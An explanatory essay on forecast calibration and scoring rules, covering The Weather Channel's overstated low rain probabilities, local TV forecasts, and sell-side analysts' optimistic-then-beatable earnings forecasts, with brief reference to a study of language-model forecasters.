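# Commercial incentives to publish miscalibrated forecasts, and what they imply for AI predictors

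## What is a calibrated forecast?

Companies and public agencies publish forecasts of things such as tomorrow's rain, next quarter's profits, the traffic on an unbuilt road, and the risk that a borrower will default. Some forecasts give a single figure and others give a probability. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, since a 20% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. A long record is much stronger evidence, and meteorologists, statisticians and economists have developed measures to assess such records. These measures matter commercially because a forecaster can sometimes earn more, or attract less blame, by publishing something other than its best estimate.

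The provider is the firm or agency that publishes a forecast. The audience is everyone who reads and acts on it. The paying client is whoever pays for the forecast, and may not be part of the audience. For example, when a company pays for a credit rating of its own bonds, the audience is investors. An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities or estimates of future events, whether it is a specialised product or a general assistant.

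### Calibration, sharpness and mean error

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on. The usual check is a calibration chart, which statisticians call a reliability diagram. The chart groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against the forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal.

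How near a calibrated forecaster's results fall to the diagonal depends partly on luck. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) allows for this with a band around the diagonal that would hold 99% of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results. By its formula, if a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on forty days, it could rain on anything from about 4% to 36% of them and the result would still fall within the band. With a thousand forecasts, the band narrows to between 17% and 23%. The results also depend on how the forecasts are grouped. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) charts one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal groups, and the three charts differ drastically.

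Calibration is easy to achieve if the forecasts don't have to be useful. Where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That 20% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is how far forecasts move away from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, measured sharpness by the variance of the forecasts, which is zero when the forecast never changes.

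*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) adopts the standard from earlier statistical work that a forecast should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Sharpness alone is not enough, since anyone can say 0% or 100% and be wrong. A forecast for nine days ahead is harder than one for tomorrow, so it should be less sharp, staying closer to the base rate. But as Bickel and Kim point out, there is no reason for it to be worse calibrated.

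Mean error, the average forecast minus the average outcome, is the crudest of the measures. If it is positive, the forecasts are too high on average. It also works for amounts such as profits, where there are no probabilities to calibrate. But a mean error of zero is weak evidence of calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn to judge probabilities, distinguishes over-prediction, where the stated probabilities are too high across the whole range, from over-extremity, where they are too close to 0% and 100%. Mean error detects over-prediction, but it can be zero despite over-extremity because the forecasts that are too high offset the ones that are too low.

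### The Brier score

The most common single score comes from a short 1950 article by Glenn Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of writing down what they thought would happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower is better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of today's 0 to 1. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.095 on today's scale, while a forecast of 30% every day would have scored 0.21.

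The score splits into three parts. Take all the occasions on which the forecaster said *q*, and suppose the event happened on a fraction *g* of them. The average score in that group works out as *g*(1 − *g*) + (*q* − *g*)². The second term is the penalty for saying *q* where *g* would have been right. Now average over all the groups. The first term becomes *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the base rate, less the spread of the group frequencies around *f*. That gives

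Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) + average of (*q* − *g*)² − average of (*g* − *f*)²

or, in words, outcome variance plus miscalibration minus resolution. The outcome variance measures how hard the task is, and Bickel and colleagues note that the forecaster controls the other two terms but not this one. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate occasions on which the event is likely from occasions on which it isn't. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster it equals the variance of the forecasts, so resolution is in effect sharpness that the outcomes have borne out.

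Some invented numbers may help. Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100. Eighty of the days are settled, with rain on 8 of them, and twenty are unsettled, with rain on 12. The outcome variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for everyone. Here is how four imaginary forecasters would do:

| Forecaster | Says on settled days | Says on unsettled days | Mean error | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
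| Constant | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Careful | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Damp | 25% | 60% | +0.12 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Bold | 5% | 80% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.130 |

Bold has a mean error of zero, but it is wrong on both kinds of day. Damp predicts too much rain, a fault that researchers have looked for in commercial weather forecasts, but it still beats Constant, which is perfectly calibrated. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, also warns that a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

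A real AI forecaster's Brier score can be broken down in the same way. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave several language models questions from the betting site Polymarket, without web search or background material. On questions that resolved after the training cutoff, an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Opus had an outcome variance of 0.215, miscalibration of 0.012 and resolution of 0.034, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have lowered its Brier score by only 0.012. The bigger shortfall was in telling likely events from unlikely ones, which is hard without the news.

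### Why an honest report scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p* and reports *q*. Rain, which has probability *p*, brings a score of (1 − *q*)², and a dry day brings *q*². So

expected score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecast does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Shading means reporting a forecast that differs from one's best estimate in a chosen direction. Shading by *d* therefore worsens the expected score by *d*².

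If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 5% and says so, the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, where lower is better. Saying 20% instead raises it to 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.070. The difference is 0.0225, or 0.15², the square of the gap between the two forecasts. The 20% forecast scores better on the one day in twenty when it rains, 0.64 against about 0.90, but it scores worse on the other nineteen, 0.04 against 0.0025, and those losses add up to more than the gain.

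A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well, and the Brier score qualifies. Many scores that look reasonable are not proper. If the Brier score averaged the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believed 5% would expect a score of 0.095 by saying 5% and 0.05 by saying 0%, where lower is better. The forecaster would do best to round every probability below one half down to zero.

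The expected penalty of *d*² is calculated from the forecaster's own belief. If that belief is wrong, shading may happen to correct it. For example, someone who believes 5% where it rains 15% of the time will score better by saying 20%. The argument also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the Brier score, because a bonus for passing some threshold no longer makes honesty the best policy. An income that depends on subscribers departs even further from the assumption. Because the penalty is squared, it is very small for a little shading. Shading by five percentage points adds 0.0025, which a small outside reward could easily outweigh.

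Rewarding calibration directly can encourage misreporting, because most measures of calibration are not proper in this sense. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who, under such a measure, has reason to misreport the risk of a tumour so that the predictions look better calibrated. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to cancel old errors with deliberate new ones. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on ten days and it rained on five of them. On each of the next ten days, the right forecast is 10%. If the forecaster says 30% again and it rains on one of those days, it will have rained on six of the twenty days given a 30% chance. The 30% forecasts are then perfectly calibrated, even though the ten new ones were each 20 points too high.

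### Four causes of a miscalibrated forecast

Suppose a provider's 20% forecasts come true 5% of the time. There are at least four ways this could have come about.

A forecaster may be miscalibrated because they lack skill, in particular at judging how much they know. (A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated by giving the base rate.) In the experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged the probability that the cells were cancerous. At the start, almost half of their answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, though they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. Nobody in the study stood to gain from a false answer, and in the last phase a better Brier score gave participants a better chance of a $4 bonus. Even then, two of the three groups gave answers as extreme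 as before.

Forecasting tools may also cause miscalibration. Bickel and Kim found a possible example at The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster whose website gives a probability of precipitation (PoP), the stated chance of measurable rain or snow at a place in a given period. Its forecasters adjusted the PoP indirectly, by changing the verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the words. The cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, and the software appeared to treat all the dry probabilities as nearly equivalent, so a low PoP could end up too high without anyone intending it.

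Sometimes a forecaster and an evaluator have different targets in mind, mostly when the forecast is of an amount. Asked to predict next year's income, a person might give the mean of the possibilities, the median or the single most likely value, and these differ when the distribution is lopsided. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who always forecast its true mean with a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had the slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because the best forecast under absolute error is the median, which here was well below the mean. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, found the same ambiguity in nearly 4,000 answers to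 a New York Federal Reserve survey about future earnings. The answers failed a test of rationality when interpreted as means or medians but passed when interpreted as most likely values.

A forecaster may also mind errors in one direction more than the other. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom forecast too low on average. A standard test, which treats errors in both directions as equally bad, rejected rationality for close to 30% of them. When the test allowed for a greater aversion to forecasting too high, the rate fell to about 5%, roughly what chance alone would produce. They add that, with so few forecasts per person, the more generous test would miss much real irrationality.

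The remaining cause is shading for gain, in which a forecaster publishes something other than their best estimate because it pays. This can be hard to distinguish from having a different aim. Elliott and colleagues mention analysts whose fees depend on what clients think of their ability as one possible source of biased forecasts. A biased probability is harder to excuse as a different aim than a biased amount. "Expected profit" is often ambiguous in practice, but "20%" is a claim about how often something happens. A provider who thinks a missed storm is worse than a false alarm can say so in words without changing the probability.

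A calibration chart cannot show which of these causes is at work. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency, how well it matches the forecaster's judgement, from its quality, how well it matches what happened. The chart plots published forecasts against outcomes and leaves out the forecaster's judgement, so a point at 20% stated and 5% observed looks the same whatever the cause. Elliott and colleagues prove something similar for the standard tests of bias, which cannot distinguish a forecaster who uses information badly from one who uses it well but has more to lose from errors in one direction. They also show that the two effects can cancel, so passing the tests doesn't rule out either one. To narrow down the cause, an investigator needs evidence from outside the chart, such as the forecaster's estimate before publication, the software's output before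 anyone edited it, or a change in the error when the reward for it is removed.

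## Do commercial weather forecasters predict too much rain?

The Weather Channel's 20% chance of rain is the usual example of a forecast distorted for commercial gain. In the popular account, it rained only about 5% of the time when the company forecast 20%, and the company preferred to overstate the chance. Measurements from 2004 to 2006 support the 5% figure, but the company's preference is harder to establish. Some other commercial forecasters have predicted too little rain.

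### The Weather Channel, 2004 to 2006

The company kept no archive of its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim collected their own. Every day from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006, they copied the ten-day forecast from weather.com for one city in each US state, and later compared it with hourly measurements from the nearest weather station. They dropped eight cities because the station was too far away, which left 42 cities and 169,163 probability-of-precipitation forecasts (PoPs). Each PoP covered the twelve hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and at least a hundredth of an inch of water counted as rain.

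It rained in about 21% of these periods. The same-day forecasts had a mean error of +0.052, or about five percentage points. The error was +0.029 in the cool season (October to March) and +0.086 in the warm season, although rain was slightly less common in the warm months. The mean error was positive at every lead time except seven days.

Most of the same-day error came from PoPs of 20%. The company gave this forecast 4,930 times, more often than any other, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. These forecasts made up 28% of the total and were 14.5 percentage points too high, so they contributed about 0.041 of the 0.052 same-day error. The 30% forecasts were also too high, and did no better than the base rate would have done. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

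An error like this barely raises the Brier score. Being 14.5 points too high adds 0.145², or 0.021, to the score of each 20% forecast, which is 0.006 averaged over all same-day forecasts. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.095, so correcting every 20% forecast would have lowered it only to about 0.089.

The company's method makes the excess more surprising. The company published the highest hourly PoP in each twelve-hour period as the PoP for the whole period. The chance of rain at some point in twelve hours is never lower than the chance in any single hour and is usually higher, so this rule alone would have made the forecasts too low.

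The long-range forecasts had a different fault. Eight days ahead, The Weather Channel gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times out of 16,815 and a 50% chance only 95 times. Nobody could justify a 60% forecast so far in advance, when the base rate is only a little over a third of that. Nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast was. The eight-day forecasts had a Brier score 12% worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and the nine-day forecasts were 8% worse. Human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts beyond six days, so these came more or less straight from the computer.

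Publishing such forecasts at all may have been a commercial choice. In Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, a 2007 trade-press article, Weather Channel executive Raymond Ban described the industry as "pretending to know things that we don't know". The article also reports that a Boston television station cut its forecast from five days to four, partly because its chief meteorologist felt more confident about four. Viewers rang to complain, and the station soon restored the fifth day. The station followed its viewers' wishes over its meteorologist's judgement, though the dispute was about how far ahead to forecast rather than how much rain to predict.

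### Why 20% meant 5%

The commercial explanation comes from a 2012 magazine article and the book *The Signal and the Noise*, both by Nate Silver, a statistician and journalist. Curry reprints the relevant passage of the article in *The weatherman is not a moron*. Silver wrote that forecasters catered to viewers, who don't mind an unexpectedly dry day but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecasts had "zero bias in precipitation", then "we'd probably be in trouble".

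Bickel and Kim suggested that the cause might be the editing software described earlier, which apparently treated all PoPs below about 30% as nearly equivalent. That would also explain why 10% was oddly rare. In its same-day forecasts, the company gave 0% on 4,316 occasions and 20% on 4,930, but 10% on only 2,469.

Both explanations depend on Rose, who was a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel when Bickel and Kim did their research. Rose explained to them how the forecasts were produced, and later told Silver what would have happened without the bias. The two accounts are compatible, since the software may have raised small chances of rain while the company had no commercial reason to fix it. This is an inference, because neither account describes an instruction to bias the forecasts or a decision to leave the software alone.

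The larger error in the warm season fits either explanation, because people hold more picnics in summer and forecasters presumably also change "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder" most often then. The PoPs from before the forecasters' edits would show whether editing introduced the excess, but not whether it was deliberate.

The motive is clearer for the missing 50% forecasts. Bickel and colleagues report in their later study that the company intentionally avoided 50% because it believed users would take it to mean the forecaster didn't know. But a 50% chance of rain was more than twice the base rate, so it was informative. Choosing numbers for the impression they would make lowered the quality of the forecasts. This policy makes the commercial explanation of the 20% forecasts more believable, but doesn't prove it.

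*Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* (Cook, 2012) repeats a story from Silver's book that forecasters flip a coin to change a 50% chance of rain to 40% or 60%. Bickel and Kim's counts fit this story at some lead times but not others. Two days ahead, the company forecast 40% 900 times and 60% 936 times, and forecast 50% about half as often. Eight days ahead, 60% outnumbered 40% by more than three to one, which doesn't fit a coin flip. In the same-day forecasts, 50% was more common than either 40% or 60%, so the company wasn't avoiding it.

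A reader commenting on Cook's post suggested another explanation, that rounding small probabilities up is a sensible way to allow for the chance that the weather model is wrong. Some allowance is reasonable, but if it had been the right size, rain would have followed the 20% forecasts 20% of the time. UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's public advice service, repeated on its blog a rumour that The Weather Channel shows 20% whenever there is any chance of rain. The company can't always have done this, because it issued 2,469 same-day forecasts of 10%. But if it often used 20% to mean that rain was unlikely, the chart would look much the same.

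### The larger study, 2008 to 2010

Bickel and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with almost 13 million PoPs for 734 weather stations between 1 November 2008 and 31 October 2010. They also added two providers. One was the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster. The other was CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that supplies forecasts to media, energy and travel businesses among others. The mean errors included these:

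| Provider | Days ahead | Cool season | Warm season |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel | 1 | +0.032 | +0.006 |
| The Weather Channel | 3 | −0.020 | −0.026 |
| The Weather Channel | 7 | −0.050 | −0.043 |
| The Weather Channel | 8 | +0.023 | +0.028 |
| National Weather Service | 1 | −0.017 | −0.030 |
| National Weather Service | 3 | −0.050 | −0.060 |
| CustomWeather | 1 | −0.030 | −0.064 |
| CustomWeather | 3 | −0.008 | −0.017 |

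The Weather Channel's one-day forecast error over the whole year had roughly halved since the first study, from +0.034 to about +0.02. The error fell only in the warm season, from +0.064 to +0.006, and rose in the cool season, from +0.014 to +0.032. Some of these changes may reflect the switch from 42 cities to 734 stations. Averaged over all nine lead times, the company now predicted slightly too little rain in both seasons.

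CustomWeather had the largest error of all, and it was in the dry direction. A commercial provider does not have to err towards rain, then, even if it has paying clients to please. CustomWeather's error nearly disappeared at two days ahead, which suggests a flaw in the method more than a policy. (Its PoPs covered 24 hours instead of twelve, so it was forecasting a more common event, but the mean error allows for that.)

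The National Weather Service also erred on the dry side, partly because of how its website displayed low chances. The site never showed a PoP of 0% and seldom showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues treated a blank as 0% because they thought most users would, so each hidden 10% forecast was recorded 10 percentage points too low. To account for the whole warm-season error, hidden 10% forecasts would have had to occur on 30% of days at one day ahead and 60% of days at three days ahead. The blanks probably explain only part of the error. Rounding may explain some of the rest, since Bickel and colleagues suggest reading a Weather Service forecast of 40% as covering everything from 40% to 50%.

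The government forecasts were better, even though they understated the chance of rain. One day ahead in the cool season, the Weather Service's Brier score was 47% better than a constant forecast of the base rate, compared with 42% for The Weather Channel. In the warm season, the figures were 36% and 33%. The comparison slightly favours the Weather Service in the western states, where its forecasts covered an earlier part of the day, but it was also ahead in the Northeast, where the two providers' periods matched exactly. Most US forecasts start from Weather Service data (Olson 2014, *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*), so a commercial provider could improve on the government's forecasts. Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel was not adding skill to what the government already provided.

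### Did the 20% forecast improve?

A warm-season mean error of +0.006 might suggest that The Weather Channel had solved its problem, but errors in opposite directions were cancelling out. *What's the chance of rain?*, a series of regional tables drawn from the second study, shows how often it rained after each forecast. These are the results for one-day forecasts of 20%, 30% and 70% in seven of the study's nine regions:

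| Region | 20%, warm | 20%, cool | 30%, warm | 30%, cool | 70%, warm | 70%, cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 7% | 13% | 28% | 31% | 84% | 75% |
| Southwest | 11% | 6% | 26% | 20% | 73% | 65% |
| South | 11% | 10% | 26% | 28% | 76% | 77% |
| Southeast | 12% | 13% | 26% | 32% | 86% | 87% |
| Northeast | 11% | 11% | 31% | 19% | 87% | 77% |
| Central | 12% | 10% | 31% | 21% | 84% | 78% |
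| East North Central | 11% | 7% | 28% | 15% | 77% | 73% |

The 20% forecast overstated the chance of rain in every region and both seasons. Rain followed it between 6% and 13% of the time, so the forecast was typically about twice as high as it should have been. The 10% forecast was also too high, since rain followed it between 2% and 6% of the time. In the first study, rain followed the 20% forecast only 5.5% of the time, but that figure was for same-day forecasts, which the second study left out. The difference could therefore come from the lead time rather than any improvement by the company.

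At the high end of the scale, the forecasts were too low. After a one-day forecast of 70%, it rained more than 70% of the time everywhere except in the Southwest during the cool season. Nationwide in the warm season, it rained 84% of the time after a 70% forecast, more often than after an 80% forecast. So the forecasts were too moderate at both ends, and the two errors offset each other in the average.

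The forecasts overstate the chance of rain when it is low and understate it when it is high. Silver's explanation accounts only for the overstatement, because a forecaster who fears blame for unexpected rain has a reason to turn 10% into 20%, but not 84% into 70%. The rule of publishing the highest hourly probability of precipitation might explain the low forecasts on wet days, if the company still used it.

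How often it rained after a 20% forecast also depended on the lead time. In the Northeast's warm season, it rained after 11% of the 20% forecasts made one day ahead, 21% of those made six days ahead and 27% of those made nine days ahead. A reader who learned from the one-day forecasts to discount every 20% would have underestimated the chance of rain six or nine days ahead.

### Local television

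Television stations compete for viewers more directly than websites do. Next TV estimated that news brought in 35% to 40% of a typical station's revenue, and that weather accounted for about 30% of that news revenue. If competition reliably led forecasters to predict too much rain, local television would be a good place to see it.

The best local study, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), found the opposite. It recorded the forecasts of three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service in Oklahoma City between January 1994 and March 1995. Only two of the media outlets gave a numerical probability of precipitation for each of the next seven days. Other forecasts used pictures of clouds and phrases such as "kind of crummy", which the researchers could not score.

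Both outlets for which there are numbers predicted too little rain, mainly because they gave 0% far too often. One gave a 0% chance of rain for the next day more than half the time, and it rained on 4% of those days. Seven days ahead, it gave 0% on 73% of days, and it rained on 20% of those, almost as often as on any other day. At the other outlet, it rained slightly more often after a seven-day-ahead forecast of 0% than after one of 20%. At that range, both outlets did worse than forecasting the base rate every day would have.

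Brooks and colleagues thought the stations might not have checked their own forecasts, or might have believed the public wanted something other than accuracy. They considered it plausible that ratings came first, but they did not investigate the forecasters' motives. They also saw a simpler problem, that the forecasters didn't understand or didn't use the base rate. At long range, the forecasts drifted towards zero rather than towards the base rate.

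The Kansas City study is much better known and much weaker. According to The World's *Bad weather* (2013), it began when Stefanie Eggleston, a fifth-grader in northwest Missouri, had to monitor the weather at home for a week as a school assignment. Her father, J. D. Eggleston, helped her extend the project to seven months, recording the 10 p.m. newscast on every local network and noting the Weather Service forecast. Silver's article cites a Kansas City study for the claim that when television forecasters gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry one-third of the time.

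The study drew criticism as soon as the *Freakonomics* blog published it in April 2008. In *Frickin' Freakonomics*, badmomgoodmom (2008), a blogger and member of the American Meteorological Society, objected that the Egglestons had not explained their measures, and asked whether "rain" meant rain in their own backyard. A single household can easily miss a shower that falls elsewhere in a station's forecast area. In *Freakonomics and Statistical Illiteracy*, plec (2008) argued that the results meant nothing without a baseline for comparison, such as a forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

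The missing comparison with a simpler method is needed to judge whether the forecasters had any skill, but not whether they were calibrated. If it stays dry after one in three forecasts of certain rain, those forecasts are miscalibrated. The backyard objection is more damaging because it casts doubt on the one-third figure itself. Even if that figure is right, it shows only that the 100% forecasts were too high, not whether the 20% forecasts were too high or too low.

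The more useful part of the project was its conversations with station staff, which the blog Overcoming Bias quotes. One manager said that stations did not evaluate accuracy when they hired meteorologists and that "Presentation takes precedence over accuracy." Another said that viewers cared only about the next day. Every manager and meteorologist agreed that accuracy mattered, but no station kept records of its forecasts or compared them with the weather over the long term. These remarks come from one city and were selected by an author with a strong opinion about them. Still, a station that keeps no records could have a large bias in either direction without knowing it, and could hardly be biasing its forecasts by a carefully chosen amount.

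Complaints about snow forecasts do suggest exaggeration. Next TV reports that a group of restaurant owners in Providence, Rhode Island, compared the local stations' snow forecasts with the actual snowfall and took the results to the station managers. Their organiser said the forecasts became more realistic afterwards. In Maryland, the highway agency ordered out 2,500 trucks for a snowstorm that left only a dusting, and its spokesperson said the stations would "play it up; that's their job". But restaurants and highway agencies lose money on false alarms, so they have good reason to remember them. Nobody in these stories kept a similar count of the storms the stations missed.

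### Weather apps today

It is unclear whether the wet bias persists. The second Bickel study ends in October 2010, and Silver's article uses no later data, so neither shows that weather companies exaggerate the chance of rain today. The earlier results are also a poor basis for guessing, because The Weather Channel's errors changed between the two studies and differed from those of its competitors.

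An app's forecasts can't settle the matter either without a record of how often it rained. In 2012, another reader of Cook's post looked up the week's forecast on WeatherPro, a European app, found chances as low as 5% and 10%, and took this as a sign that the company was not rounding small chances up. But a forecast of 5% is still too high if it rains only 1% of the times the app gives that forecast.

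The record would not have to be very long. Suppose rain follows 10% of an app's 20% forecasts, about the rate in the regional tables. By Bickel and Kim's formula, the 99% band for a calibrated forecaster with 110 such forecasts starts just above 10%, so a result of 10% would fall outside it. A large company could collect that many in a day by checking different cities, but neighbouring cities share the same weather, so their forecasts would provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. The investigator would also have to check whether the PoP covers an hour, a daytime period or a full day, and compare it with rain over the same hours.

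## Why are company earnings forecast too high and then too low?

Companies listed on US stock exchanges report their earnings, or profits, every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of the figure beforehand, usually in dollars per share. Forecasts made months before the announcement tend to be too high, but in the 1990s the typical forecast made in the last weeks before it was slightly too low. Lack of skill alone probably wouldn't produce such a regular change from too high to too low.

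### Who pays for the forecasts

Most of these forecasts come from sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and investment banks and write research for investors. Investors have rarely paid for this research directly. As Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar explain in *Broker Trading Volume* (2019), the money in the US has come mainly from the commissions investors pay to trade through the broker, and from the fees companies pay the bank to sell new shares (underwriting) or arrange mergers.

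Trading commissions and income from selling new shares both favour high forecasts. Good news about a company can persuade anyone to buy its shares, but bad news mostly prompts trades by people who already own them, because few investors are willing to sell short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). Bankers selling a company's new shares want a high price for them. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) quotes a 1998 *Business Week* article that put trading commissions at about five cents a share and the income from a company's first share sale at 15 to 20 times that.

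Institutional investors, such as mutual funds, want accurate forecasts. They have some power to reward accuracy because they vote for analysts in an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, and brokers pay the winners well. Company managers want a high forecast for most of the year because it supports the share price, but just before the earnings announcement they prefer one the company can beat. They can also make an analyst's job harder if the analyst displeases them, for example by not returning phone calls.

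### Does optimism help an analyst's career?

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether employers reward analysts for accuracy, optimism or both. They had no data on pay, so they studied job moves, using the forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokers between 1983 and 2000. Each year they counted the ten or so brokers with the most poll winners as high-status and the rest as low-status. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 2.7% of those at low-status brokers moved up in a given year, and 7.8% of those at high-status brokers moved down.

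To score accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked all the analysts who covered the same company by the size of their errors, which allows for some companies being harder to forecast than others. The optimism score was the share of an analyst's forecasts that were higher than the average of the other analysts' forecasts, known as the consensus. An analyst could therefore score low on optimism and still forecast too high, if everyone else was higher still. Both scores covered three years. The regressions also allowed for the analyst's experience, employer and number of companies covered, among other things. These were the differences in career moves:

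| Analyst's score | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate 10% | 41% higher | 32% lower* |
| Most optimistic 10% | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Least optimistic 10% | 6% lower* | 10% higher* |

*Not statistically significant.

The optimism rows compare analysts of similar accuracy. The most optimistic analysts had about a 5% chance of moving up each year, instead of under 3%. Employers did reward accuracy, contrary to what some regulators believed, but they also rewarded optimism and did not clearly punish pessimism.

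Accuracy mattered less when the analyst's own employer had underwritten the stock. Being among the least accurate raised the chance of moving down by about six percentage points for an analyst who covered no such stocks, but by only about four points if such stocks made up 5% of those the analyst covered. Optimism also gave analysts more protection when they covered stocks their employer had underwritten. Accuracy mattered less during the stock market boom, too. Poor accuracy raised the chance of moving down by 8.1 points before 1996 and by about 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. All of these differences are less certain than the main results, and those for underwriting and for accuracy during the boom were significant only at the 10% level.

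The job moves don't show that analysts published higher forecasts than they believed. An analyst may be sincerely optimistic and do well because brokers like to hire optimists. Hong and Kubik also point out that a high forecast needs a convincing report to support it, so some of the reward may be for the skill of writing one. Either way, the most prestigious brokers would end up with more optimistic analysts than if they hired for accuracy alone.

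### The fall to a beatable forecast

Suppose analysts first expect a company to earn $1.07 a share. Over the following months they lower the forecast to $0.99, and the company then reports $1.00. Newspapers say it beat expectations by a cent, although it earned seven cents less than analysts first expected. Critics call this lowering of the forecast the walk-down. According to the *Business Week* article, forecasts for large US companies typically started 5% to 8% above the eventual result.

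Richardson and colleagues studied earnings forecasts from 1984 to 2001. In every period, the median forecast started too high and came down as the announcement approached. In the 1980s it did not fall below the actual result, but from 1992 it did, by about one cent a share in the final month.

Even a one-cent difference between a company's earnings and the forecast can matter. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that a company's share price falls more when the company misses the latest forecast than it rises when the company beats it by the same amount. Investors also seem to reward a company for beating the forecast even when analysts had recently lowered it.

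Executives had growing reasons to care about the share price just after an announcement. They received more of their pay in share options during the 1990s, and from May 1991 they could sell the shares as soon as they exercised the options. By 1997, 80% of companies in one survey barred insiders from trading for a period before earnings announcements, so the weeks afterwards became the natural time to sell.

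If managers talk forecasts down to sell their shares at a good price, companies should beat the forecast more often when insiders are about to sell. Richardson and colleagues checked this in 53,653 quarterly results. When executives and directors were net sellers in the 20 trading days after the announcement, the company had met or beaten the last forecast 66% of the time, compared with 54% otherwise. In quarters that began with too high a forecast, the last forecast was low enough for the company to meet or beat 27% of the time when insiders then sold, and 21% of the time when they did not.

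Insiders may sell simply because good results have raised the share price. That explanation fits the first comparison better than the second, in which the company earned less than analysts had originally expected. But an analyst who honestly lowered a forecast slightly too far would produce the same sequence.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, looked for what analysts gain by going along. Their idea was that managers share private information with analysts who give them the forecasts they want. They sorted individual analysts' forecasts from 1983 to mid-2000 into four patterns and compared the accuracy of the last forecast and the analyst's risk of losing the job. The results for annual forecasts were as follows, with the rarest pattern, low then high, as the baseline:

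| First forecast | Last forecast | Accuracy | Risk of losing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Beatable | Better | Lower |
| Too high | Too high | Worse | No clear difference |
| Beatable | Beatable | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Beatable | Too high | Baseline | Baseline |

"Beatable" forecasts here include those that were exactly right. The advantage of starting high and finishing low doesn't seem to come just from crossing the actual result, which might bring an analyst's last forecast close to it whatever the managers do. The low-then-high analysts crossed it too, and their last forecasts were less accurate. The advantage was also greater where insiders had sold heavily, as Ke and Yu would expect if managers were trading information for favourable forecasts.

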